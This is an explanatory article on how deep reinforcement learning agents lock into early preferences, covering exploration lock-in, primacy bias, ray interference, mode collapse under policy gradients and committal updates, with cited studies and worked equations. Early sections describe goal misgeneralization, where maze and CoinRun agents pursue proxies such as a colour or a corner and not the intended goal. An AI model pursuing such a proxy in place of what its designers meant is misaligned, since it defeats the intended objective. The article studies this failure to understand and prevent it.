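# Primacy bias and self-reinforcing exploration lock-in in deep reinforcement learning

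## How does a reinforcement learning agent shape its own training data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward for its actions. Training adjusts the agent to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part of the agent that training adjusts is a neural network.

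A reinforcement learning agent learns from its own experience rather than a ready-made dataset, and that experience depends on its actions. Chance events early in training can therefore affect what the agent has the opportunity to learn later. This can go wrong in at least two ways. *Exploration lock-in* is a state in which the agent's behaviour no longer produces the data that would change that behaviour. *Primacy bias* is a tendency to fit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave an agent stuck at the same poor level of performance.

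### An agent in a maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on computer-generated mazes, each containing a yellow diagonal line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment and described the set-up in detail. Each maze is a "level", and the layout and the position of the line vary between levels. The agent sees the maze as a small image and can step in four directions. The only reward is 10 for reaching the line, which ends the episode. If the agent does not reach the line, the episode ends after 500 steps.

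In another experiment in the same paper, the target always sat in the top right corner. If the yellow line usually lay in that corner, the agent could collect plenty of reward by learning "go to yellow", "go to the line" or "go where the line usually is". If the designer meant the line, yellowness and the corner would be reward correlates, which go along with reward during training but aren't what the designer meant to reward. A reward correlate that the trained agent pursues in place of the intended goal is a proxy goal. In the original colour experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out the cases where the red line blocked the way. The agent could still navigate a maze well but was heading for the wrong thing, which is called goal misgeneralization.

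An agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Some methods adjust those probabilities directly, which is how the maze agents learned. In other methods, the network produces value estimates, which predict how much reward will follow each action, with later reward counting for less. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

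An agent can also explore, which means trying actions other than those it currently rates best. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that never explores may keep repeating mediocre behavior. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with some small probability ε and its top-rated action otherwise.

Each training run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed set the network's initial weights and the training levels, and changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred.

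### Once round the loop

Put an agent that uses value estimates at a fork in the maze, where it can go left or right. Say its estimates are 2.0 for left and 1.9 for right, and that the gap is an accident of the initial weights. (The numbers are invented.)

With ε at 0.1, the agent goes left about 95 times in 100, because half of its random choices also land on left. That is the behaviour. The data follow from it: nineteen records of going left for every record of going right. A record, or transition, holds the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that came next. The update then moves the estimate for the action taken part of the way towards a target. In Q-learning, a standard method, the target is

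r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate for action a′ in the next situation s′, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Using the network's own estimates as part of the target goes by the name of bootstrapping. Once the estimates have moved, a different passage may come out on top, and the behaviour changes, and with it the next batch of data.

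Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the same loop between action choices and training data in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the network rates moving left as the best action, most of its training samples come from the left-hand side, until it starts to rate moving right more highly. They warned that this loop could trap the network in a poor solution or make its weights diverge.

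In supervised learning, a model's predictions do not change its training data. A network that learns to label photographs, for example, trains on a fixed collection, and a wrong guess about a photograph does not remove it. Each photograph also comes with the correct label, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward only for the action it took, so an agent that goes left learns nothing directly about going right.

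In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) used a toy problem to isolate the effect of an agent generating its own training data. The problem has two situations, each with one correct action out of two. The situations share a parameter, so learning one tends to disturb the other. When the agent learned from its own actions, it often mastered one situation and then stalled for a long time before learning the other. The stalls vanished when the same network trained on the correct answers, although the situations disturbed each other just as much. They also vanished when the agent collected its data by acting uniformly at random.

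Let u be the probability that the policy picks the correct action in a situation. Under supervised learning, the update towards that action scales with 1 − u, so it is largest when the network is most wrong. For a reinforcement learning agent, the update scales with u(1 − u), because the agent has to take the correct action before it can be rewarded for it. At u = 0.01, the agent's update is a hundred times smaller than the supervised one.

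So far the agent has learned on-policy, from data that its current policy generated. Off-policy learning uses data from an older or a different policy. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues learned off-policy from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that held the most recent million frames. Each update used 32 transitions drawn at random from the buffer. This averages the training data over many earlier versions of the agent, so a switch from left to right at the fork no longer changes the whole training set at once. The buffer still contains only what some version of the agent has done.

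A buffer also allows the agent to train on the same transition many times. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step taken in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step but means training on staler data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Sources disagree about how high the ratio can go before performance suffers. The survey cites a 2017 result in which performance fell once the ratio passed a modest threshold. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that four or more updates per step are now common in top-performing agents, and that the ratio can be raised much further without any loss in performance. The disagreement matters particularly for early experience, because the oldest transitions in a growing buffer have been available for training the longest.

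### The loop also corrects mistakes

The loop can also correct the agent's errors. Suppose the left branch of the fork is a dead end worth nothing, but the agent values it at 2.0 and the right branch at 1.9. The agent goes left and finds nothing. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, this visit lowers the estimate for left to 1.8, and the agent now prefers right. The agent tries the actions it overrates, and trying them exposes the error, which Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call corrective feedback in *DisCor*.

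Underrated actions are not corrected in the same way, because the agent rarely tries them. Suppose instead that both passages lead to the line, left by a long route (worth 3) and right by a short cut (worth 6). Each trip left raises the left estimate towards 3, while the right estimate stays at 1.9 until the agent goes right at random. Three tries would raise the right estimate to just over 3, and the agent would then prefer right. Those three tries take about sixty visits to the fork when ε is 0.1, and they never happen when ε is zero.

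An experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) gives some idea of how much agents rely on correcting their errors by acting on them. The researchers trained agents in pairs. Both agents had the same architecture and trained on identical batches in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn, although its partner learned from the same data. Across 57 Atari games, the two disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. The passive agent's errors differed from its partner's, and it could not discover them by acting on them. It did better relative to its partner when the active agent acted more randomly, because the data then included more of the actions the passive agent might have misjudged.

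Corrective feedback can also fail in a way that exploration does not fix. The fork example assumed that the targets were correct, but under bootstrapping they are themselves estimates. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a seven-state tree that gives reward only at the leaves. The agent passes through the root on every attempt but rarely reaches any given leaf. Wrong estimates at the leaves therefore feed into the states above them, and visiting those upper states more often does not correct the leaf estimates. In their test problems, learning could settle far from the correct values even when the learner received every possible transition, weighted by how often the policy would encounter it.

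### Three ways to end up in the corner

Suppose the trained maze agent walks to the top right corner and stays there, even when the line is somewhere else. At least three quite different training histories could have produced this behavior.

In one scenario, exploration lock-in, the agent never collected the corrective data. Some training levels had the line elsewhere, but early success in the corner led the agent to go there every time and wait until its 500 steps ran out. It never touched a line outside the corner, so it never received a reward that could weaken the habit. To show this, one would check that the agent's records contain no rewarded visits to lines elsewhere, or that such visits have stopped. One would then supply the missing experience, for instance by starting some episodes right next to a line outside the corner, and see whether the same network, starting from its current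 weights, changes its behavior. If it does not, missing data were not the only problem.

An agent can also fail because its network can no longer learn from the data it has collected. In the maze, such an agent has come across lines all over, and its buffer holds the transitions, but further training on them no longer improves the policy. One way to test for this is to keep the data and replace the network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that had learned poorly on a simulated running task. A freshly initialised agent that started with the failing agent's buffer improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The fresh agent also collected data of its own, so the test does not isolate the old buffer completely, but if the first agent had failed for lack of useful data, its buffer should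 not have helped the fresh agent so much. The test is less informative if the fresh network fails, because the buffer may still have been adequate for the agent that filled it, as the paired Atari agents showed.

The line may also have been in the corner in every training level. Then neither more exploration nor a fresh network would help, because heading for the corner would earn as much as heading for the line in all of those mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Here, "proxy goal" means the rival reward function itself, whether or not any agent pursues it. Training on such levels never penalises optimal pursuit of the proxy.

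The evidence for this kind of failure comes more from the levels than from the agent. Researchers look for levels where the goal and its proxy differ, add some if there are none, and retrain the agent. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level and agents learn to run right and ignore it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

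An agent may still pursue the proxy when distinguishing levels exist but are rare. If 1% of levels have the line outside the corner, and the maximum reward per level is 1, then ignoring those lines lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as good enough. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the maze target's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. That result alone does not settle whether the agent collected too few informative episodes or learned too little from those it had.

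The failures can also make one another worse. Nikishin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a network that learns badly plays badly, and so collects worse data to learn from. An agent can also make its own data ambiguous. According to *Bad Habits* (2023), an agent's usual routes can create correlations that hold only along those routes. A maze might then contain everything needed to tell the line from the corner, but only in places the agent no longer visits.

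## Why can a slight early preference grow?

In the fork example, one passage was better than the other, and the agent risked never discovering that. A preference can also grow between equally good options. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the line, A and B, and a dead end, C. Routes A and B each give a reward of 1, and C gives 0. An agent that starts out slightly more likely to take A than B can end up taking A almost every time.

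### Two routes that pay the same

This agent learns by a policy gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more probable by following the gradient of expected reward. The network gives each option j a score θj, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

pj = exp(θj) / Z, where Z = exp(θA) + exp(θB) + exp(θC).

Expected reward, J, is the chance of taking a route that pays, so J = pA + pB. After each action, the simplest policy gradient update raises that action's logit by r(1 − p), where r is the reward and p is the action's probability. It lowers every other logit by r times that option's own probability. (A small step size multiplies all of this.) Averaging over the actions the policy might take gives the expected rate of change:

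dθj/dt = pj (rj − J).

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derive the same rule in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Most implementations first subtract a number called a baseline from the reward, which can make individual updates less erratic without changing their average.

The bracket is the same for A and B, because both pay 1. The factor pj differs, and it favours whichever option is already ahead. Subtracting B's rate from A's gives the growth of A's lead:

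d/dt log(pA/pB) = (pA − pB)(1 − J).

The right-hand side is positive whenever A is ahead and the agent still sometimes fails. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a version for any number of outcomes with any rewards.

If a policy starts at pA = 0.12, pB = 0.08 and pC = 0.80, A and B split the successes 60:40. A's logit then rises at a rate of 0.096 and B's at 0.064, while C's falls at 0.16. A's logit rises faster than B's because the agent takes A one and a half times as often. Softmax does give a rarer action a bigger push each time the agent takes it, which *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes as a self-regulating property. But the pushes for B and A are in the ratio 0.92 to 0.88, too small a difference to offset A's higher frequency.

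How far does the lead grow? A conserved quantity gives the answer without a simulation. By the rule above, exp(−θA) changes at the rate

−exp(−θA) · pA (1 − J) = −(1 − J)/Z,

because exp(−θA) · pA is just 1/Z. Nothing specific to A is left on the right, so exp(−θB) changes at the same rate, and the difference exp(−θA) − exp(−θB) never changes. The sum of the three logits is also constant, since the expected updates cancel. Setting that sum to zero, the difference in this example is about −0.82 throughout training. These two constraints fix the split between A and B at every level of expected reward.

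| Expected reward | Split between A and B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 60:40 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 65:35 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 72:28 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 77:23 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 89:11 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 96:4 | 0.04 |

B's probability nearly triples at first, as the agent learns to avoid the dead end. A's growth comes at B's expense only later. In the long run A's share tends to 1, because A's logit can rise without limit, while B's can never rise above about 0.2, since exp(−θB) can never fall below 0.82. This shift is slow near the end, when B's share falls only about tenfold for each hundredfold cut in the failure rate.

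The factor 1 − J means that A's lead grows only as a by-product of the agent learning to avoid C. An agent that starts with the same 60:40 split but already succeeds 90% of the time reaches only about 70:30 by the time it succeeds 99% of the time. If the agent never fails, the expected update is zero and the split does not change. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove more generally in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once a policy puts all its probability on correct answers, any division among them is a stationary point.

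An exact tie would also persist on average, but real agents learn from finite samples, and a batch usually contains more of one option than the other. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a softmax policy over a small set of outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output started with a higher probability, it came to dominate. One correct output still came to dominate when all outputs started equally likely, but which one was arbitrary.

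### An update that keeps the ratio

The amplification depends on the form of the update. An alternative called the natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the logits. For this policy, the effect is to remove the factor pj:

dθj/dt = rj − J.

The logits of both routes now grow at the rate 1 − J, so the gap between them stays constant and the split stays at 60:40. When expected reward reaches 99%, the agent takes A with probability 0.594 and B with probability 0.396.

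This protection assumes that A and B earn the same reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) applies both updates to a reward that increases with how often the policy's other samples agree with an answer, so the more common answer earns more. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of A to B would then grow at the rate pA − pB, and the early lead would compound.

The factor pj can slow learning even when the learner sees the reward for every action. Hennes and colleagues showed this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner could see what each action would have earned in every round, so more exploration would have given it no new data. Softmax policy gradient was still slow to switch to tails, because it had made tails improbable and the size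 of the update scaled with that probability. Adding a useless third action that forfeited the round made the problem much worse, and the learner's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game. Under Hedge, an older algorithm that matches the natural gradient in this setting, the shortfall stayed nearly constant.

*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a stronger guarantee for a natural-gradient method that must estimate its values from experience and uses them to update a softmax policy. With high probability, the policy stays within a fixed distance of the optimal policy that divides its choices equally among all the best actions. This distance becomes infinite if any of those actions loses all its probability, so the agent cannot drop any of them during training. The proof assumes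 a simple linear model, a uniform starting policy, and a great deal of data between policy updates.

With less data, chance can still move the ratio. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck. The typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per update. In the textbook model of drift, the probability that a variant with no advantage eventually takes over equals its current share. If the same held here, A would take over in about 60 runs out of 100 and B in the other 40. But the drift may stop before either takes over, because methods that compare each reward with the group's average make no update when every sample succeeds.

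When two options are equally good, natural gradients therefore leave the outcome to chance, whereas ordinary policy gradients systematically favour whichever option is ahead. The random seed can change which option wins under either method, but with ordinary gradients a small chance lead early in training is enough, because later updates enlarge it.

### Concentration among correct answers

*Rate or Fate?* extends the analysis to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model is rewarded when its answer passes an automatic check. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues treat each recurring way of solving a problem as a single option, like a route through the maze.

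Let yi be the share of correct answers that use approach i. In the limit of large groups and small steps,

dyi/dt = κ yi (yi − S), where S = y1² + y2² + … .

The multiplier κ is the same for every correct approach. Let S be the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use the same approach. An approach gains share if its own share exceeds S. With a 60:40 split between approaches A and B, S is 0.52, so A grows and B shrinks. With shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, S is 0.345, so the runner-up also gains a little at first. But S rises as the leader grows, and once it exceeds the runner-up's share, the runner-up shrinks too. If one approach starts ahead of all the others, its share eventually approaches 100%.

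With two correct options and one wrong one, dividing by the spread of rewards changes how fast the policy moves along the path in the table above but not the path itself, so the split is still 89:11 at 99% success. Errors in the automatic check also change the speed but not the winner, as long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Wrong approaches instead drift towards equal shares, because training reduces the most common mistake the most.

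The coding experiments in *Rate or Fate?* measured accuracy under unreliable checks but did not track which correct approach won, so they did not test the winner-take-all result, which comes from the algebra. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) also concludes, from a simple softmax model, that the likelier of two correct answers comes to dominate. All of these derivations give each option its own logit, whereas options in a neural network share weights, and learning one thing can directly undo another.

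### Two tasks in one network

The equations for Schaul and colleagues' toy problem, with its two situations and one shared parameter, show how an early lead in one situation holds back the other. Let J1 and J2 be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations:

J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3) and J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Raising the shared parameter θ3 makes the first action more likely everywhere. That is right in situation 1 and wrong in situation 2. Write g1 for J1(1 − J1) and g2 for J2(1 − J2). Following the gradient of J1 + J2 then gives

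dJ1/dt = 2g1² − g1g2

dJ2/dt = 2g2² − g1g2.

The first term in each equation is the progress on a task from its own rewards, and the second is the damage done by learning the other task. The damage is the same size for both tasks, but the progress differs because it depends on the square of g, which is small when the agent rarely acts correctly.

At J1 = 0.2 and J2 = 0.1, g1 is 0.16 and g2 is 0.09. The first task improves at a rate of 0.0512 − 0.0144, or about 0.037, and the second at 0.0162 − 0.0144, or about 0.002. The first task's performance is therefore twice as high, but it is improving about twenty times as fast. When J1 reaches about 0.24, J2 starts to fall. In a numerical solution of the equations, J2 drops to about 0.07 and does not begin to recover until J1 is around 0.85.

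Schaul and colleagues call the dynamics winner-take-all at any point where one task is improving and no other task is. Here the first task wins when g1 is at least twice g2, and the second wins when g2 is at least twice g1. Training from the starting point above begins just outside the first region and soon enters it. When both success rates are close to zero, g is nearly equal to J, so a task wins if it is at least twice as likely to succeed as the other. If starting points near the origin are spread evenly over all directions, most of them (about 59%) have an imbalance this large.

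After the winning task is nearly learned, overall performance levels off until the other task starts to improve. About half of the simulated runs that began with J1 + J2 = 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than on a balanced path. With eight competing tasks, runs typically went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

Both ingredients are necessary. Without a shared parameter, the winner-take-all regions disappear. The plateaus also disappear under supervised learning or uniform exploration, as the previous section described, and the equations make the reason visible. Under supervised learning,

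dJ1/dt = g1(1 − 2J1 + J2),

and likewise for J2 with the subscripts swapped. At the same starting point of 0.2 and 0.1, the rates are 0.112 and 0.090. The weaker task now learns almost as fast as the stronger one. Uniform exploration has much the same effect, because an agent that picks between two actions at random finds the correct one half the time, no matter how bad its policy is.

This model has three parameters, and Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning. Tasks can help each other as well as interfere with each other. Still, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found a similar pattern in a language model, which learned a hard problem more slowly when an unrelated easy one was added to its training.

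### Delay or permanent loss

Both mechanisms speed up learning on whatever is already ahead, so they look alike early on, but they end differently. In ray interference, the agent can still gain reward from the neglected task. Once J1 reaches 1, g1 is zero, the damage term vanishes, and J2 rises at the rate 2g2². The state with one task mastered and the other at zero is a saddle point, so any small success on the second task moves the agent away from it and toward success on both, which is the only stable end point.

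The delay may still outlast the training run. With J1 at 1, J2 starts rising quickly after roughly 1/(2 × J2) in the units of these equations, which is about 7 if J2 has fallen to 0.07 and about 500 if it has fallen to 0.001. With finite samples, an agent that never happens to succeed on the second task gets no signal from it.

A tie between A and B has no such recovery. An agent that always takes A already earns the maximum, so reward gives it no reason to go back to B. Collecting more data about B would not help either, because the data would only confirm that B is as good as A. (Settling permanently on an option that pays less is a different matter, and needs further conditions.)

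Restoring B therefore takes something beyond the original objective. A common addition is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the policy from before training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the option's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Equally rewarded options get the same multiplier, so A and B would return to their original 60:40. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, would instead bring them to 50:50.

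Sinha and colleagues argue that such additions only oppose the collapse, which they describe as independent of entropy regularisation. That claim is too strong for the best attainable policy, because adding a bonus changes which policy is best. They have a point, though, because the effect can be small. In the maze example, dropping B altogether adds a penalty of only about 0.51β. With β at 0.01, that is about half a percent of the reward for a successful trip, which is small compared with the noise in most training runs.

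Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the rewarded outcome, which cancels the factor pj. The log-ratio of A to B then changes at the rate −2(pA − pB), so the lead shrinks until the two probabilities are equal. Uniform exploration would have the same effect on average, apart from the speed, as long as the update did not correct for how actions were chosen.

Sinha and colleagues tested the remedy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. Ordinary GRPO ended up mostly in one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the rescaled version reached all four. On a four-dimensional grid, the rescaled version came closer to the intended spread than ordinary GRPO, but by a much smaller margin. In practice, the method estimates each probability from the current group of samples, so it cannot boost a route the agent has stopped taking.

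## When does an agent settle for good on a worse option?

In the last section, route A's growing lead did not reduce the agent's reward, because route B gave the same reward. An agent can also settle on an option that gives less reward, even when its average update shifts it toward the better one. Whether it recovers depends on how quickly it stops trying alternatives.

### Never trying the better option

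Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated this with an agent that faces the same choice over and over. The better option always pays 1 and the worse one always pays 0. The agent picks the better option with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the function used for the two-task network above. It learns by natural policy gradient with a baseline b. After each choice, θ changes by

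α(1 − b)/p if the agent chose the better option, or

αb/(1 − p) if it chose the worse one,

where α is the step size. Weighting each change by its probability gives an average of α(1 − b) + αb = α. So the average update always moves the agent towards the better option, whatever the baseline.

If the baseline b is −1, choosing the worse option changes θ by −α/(1 − p), which makes the agent more likely to choose it again. This happens because the option's reward of 0 is 1 more than the baseline. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal, meaning that an update makes whatever action the agent just took more likely, whether or not it was a good one.

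Suppose θ starts at −1 and α is 0.5. The table follows an agent that happens to choose the worse option every time.

| Step | θ before the choice | Chance of the worse option | Chance of an unbroken run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −1.68 | 0.843 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −2.28 | 0.907 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −2.83 | 0.944 | 0.53 |
| 5 | −3.36 | 0.966 | 0.51 |
| 10 | −5.90 | 0.997 | 0.49 |

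The last column is the product of the chances in the column before it. It levels off at about 0.48, so nearly half of all such agents never try the better option. Each factor in the product is 1 − p, and p soon shrinks by about 40% per step. The values of p therefore add up to a finite total, which keeps the infinite product above zero.

For any θ0 ≤ 0 and b < 0, Chung and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the worse option forever is at least

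(1 − exp(θ0)) · (1 − exp(θ0 + αb))^(−1/(αb)).

Here that comes to about 0.38. This is lower than 0.48 partly because the proof uses a change in θ of only 0.5 per step, and the real steps are larger.

The average update is right even though so many runs fail, because the average depends on rare, very large corrections that many runs never receive. At step 10, for example, choosing the better option would raise θ by about 365, but the chance of choosing it is only about 1 in 365. This is exploration lock-in without a learning problem, since trying the better option once would transform the policy.

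The overall failure rate is higher than 0.48, because an agent that tries the better option can still settle on the worse one. Choosing the better option at step 1 raises θ from −1 to 2.7, but one choice of the worse option would then lower θ to −5.4.

Chung and colleagues also simulated the two-option problem with the baseline at −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps for each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size grew. (The 0.48 figure applies only to the starting point and step size in the table.)

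### Lower variance is not the cure

Researchers usually subtract a baseline to make updates less noisy. With two options, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates is 1 − p. It solves the problem because both possible updates then equal α, so θ rises at every step.

With three options, the same method can fail. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent chooses the options with probabilities 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01. The minimum-variance baseline is then an average of the three rewards, each weighted by the inverse of its option's probability. The worst option is the rarest, so its reward gets the most weight and pulls the baseline down to about 0.17. A reward of 0.7 is above that baseline, so each choice of the middle option makes that option more likely.

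The baseline stays near 0.17 as the agent keeps choosing the middle option, because the natural gradient update changes only the logit of the option just taken, so the probabilities of the other two stay in the ratio 5:1. As in the two-option case, the agent has a positive probability of never choosing anything else.

A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this. Drawing the best option makes it more likely, and drawing either of the others makes that one less likely, which also helps the best option. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best option with probability 1, despite its higher variance.

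They also compared two baselines with identical variance, made by adding 0.5 to the minimum-variance baseline or subtracting 0.5 from it. The agents started with only about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best option. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached it, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the option worth 0.7. When the agents started out equally likely to choose each option, the minimum-variance baseline did very well, but the lower one still failed in some runs.

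Evidence from longer tasks is more mixed. One task used a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Natural gradient agents with the lowest baseline got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more but did not fully converge on the best policy. With ordinary policy gradients in the same rooms, changing the baseline made little difference in one experiment, and in another the extra randomness from a higher baseline reduced the reward.

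### How fast is too fast?

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned "committal" into a measurable quantity. Suppose an agent happens to choose option a at every step, and let πt(a) be its probability of choosing a after t such steps. The committal rate of the algorithm on a is

κ = sup { k ≥ 0 : t^k · (1 − πt(a)) stays bounded as t grows }.

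If an algorithm's committal rate on an option is κ, the probability of trying anything else shrinks roughly like 1/t^κ. Mei and colleagues prove that an on-policy algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse option.

Two simple products show why the boundary lies at 1. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t², starting from t = 2, the chance of never doing so is

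(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the chance is 1/t instead, the product up to step T is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…((T − 1)/T) = 1/T,

which goes to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive, because the probability of the alternatives shrinks exponentially. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because its update to the chosen option contains the factor 1 − p, where p is that option's probability, and so shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. Natural gradients preserve the ratio between equally good options on average, which the previous section counted as an advantage. But with one sample at a time and no suitable baseline, natural policy gradient is the method that can lock in a worse option.

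A low committal rate does not by itself ensure that an agent learns the best option. An algorithm that never updates its policy has a rate of zero and never improves. Natural gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of zero, but its policy never settles, because choosing an action always makes that action less likely.

Mei and colleagues consider algorithms that commit to the best option and to at least one worse option at the same rate, as one would expect when they cannot tell the options apart in advance. Under a mild further condition, such an algorithm cannot both reach the best option with probability 1 and shrink the gap in reward faster than 1/t.

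They use this result to explain why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to the random seed. Popular methods such as PPO derive from natural gradients, so by their reasoning some seeds must fail. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best. If each run had a 50% chance of failing, ten independent runs would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. However, they assume noise-free rewards, and they overlook how much the baseline matters in their argument about PPO.

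### What a value baseline changes

A common baseline is the policy's own expected reward, J, known as the state value. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline, natural policy gradient reaches the best option with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t. The variance of the updates is still unbounded, so lower variance cannot explain this convergence.

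The baseline J is the agent's expected reward, so it moves towards the reward of the option the agent usually chooses. If the agent almost always chooses an option that pays 0.7, J is also close to 0.7, and another 0.7 is barely better than expected. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference r(a) − J is at most 1 − π(a), so the push towards an option shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The committal rate falls from infinity to 1. If the agent then tries the option that pays 1, J rises above 0.7 and the 0.7 option starts to lose probability.

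The proof uses the true value of J, which a real agent has to estimate. When rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a step size that depends on the true rewards. Even under these conditions, the agent can take a very long time to leave a worse option. In one simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the average reward was about 0.97 for the best option and about 0.95 for the runner-up. The agent initially chose the runner-up with probability 0.88 and stayed near it for about eight million steps before escaping.

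Ordinary softmax policy gradient can also be guaranteed to find the best option eventually, yet fail to find it in a realistic time. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method converges to the best option with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two options have the same average reward. In the paper's experiment with four options and ten runs per step size, every run converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at step size 100 was still far from the best option, as were three of the ten at 1,000.

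In the two-option example, if the baseline stays at −1 but the agent uses ordinary policy gradient, choosing the worse option lowers θ by αp. Once p is small, the chance that the agent has still not tried the better option after t steps falls roughly as t^(−1/α). With α at 0.5, that is 1/t², which soon becomes negligible. With α at 100, the number of steps must grow by a factor of 2^100 to halve the chance. A single choice of the worse option at the start would take θ from −1 to about −28, leaving less than one chance in a trillion of trying the better option next. The agent will try it eventually, but no training run would last long enough for that to happen.

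These proofs assume that each option's logit is a separate parameter. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result that holds for any constant step size to policies that compute each logit as a linear function of the option's features, with weights shared across options. The extension requires conditions on those features and does not cover deep networks.

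### The hot stove effect

An agent that estimates values can get stuck without any committal update. At the fork in the maze, the agent soon corrected its estimate of an overrated dead end but rarely tried an underrated short cut. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too.

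The bias can arise even when the learner never avoids an option completely. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where payoffs vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and one more otherwise. It then averages all the samples.

A learner whose first two samples average +1 ends with an estimate of about 0.17 (2/12) on average, because ten new samples dilute the lucky start. A learner whose first two average −1 ends at −2/3 on average, because one new sample dilutes the start very little. Over all learners, the average estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% finish below the true value. Each step in the arithmetic is unbiased, so the error comes entirely from making the amount of further data depend on early results. This error shrinks as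 samples accumulate.

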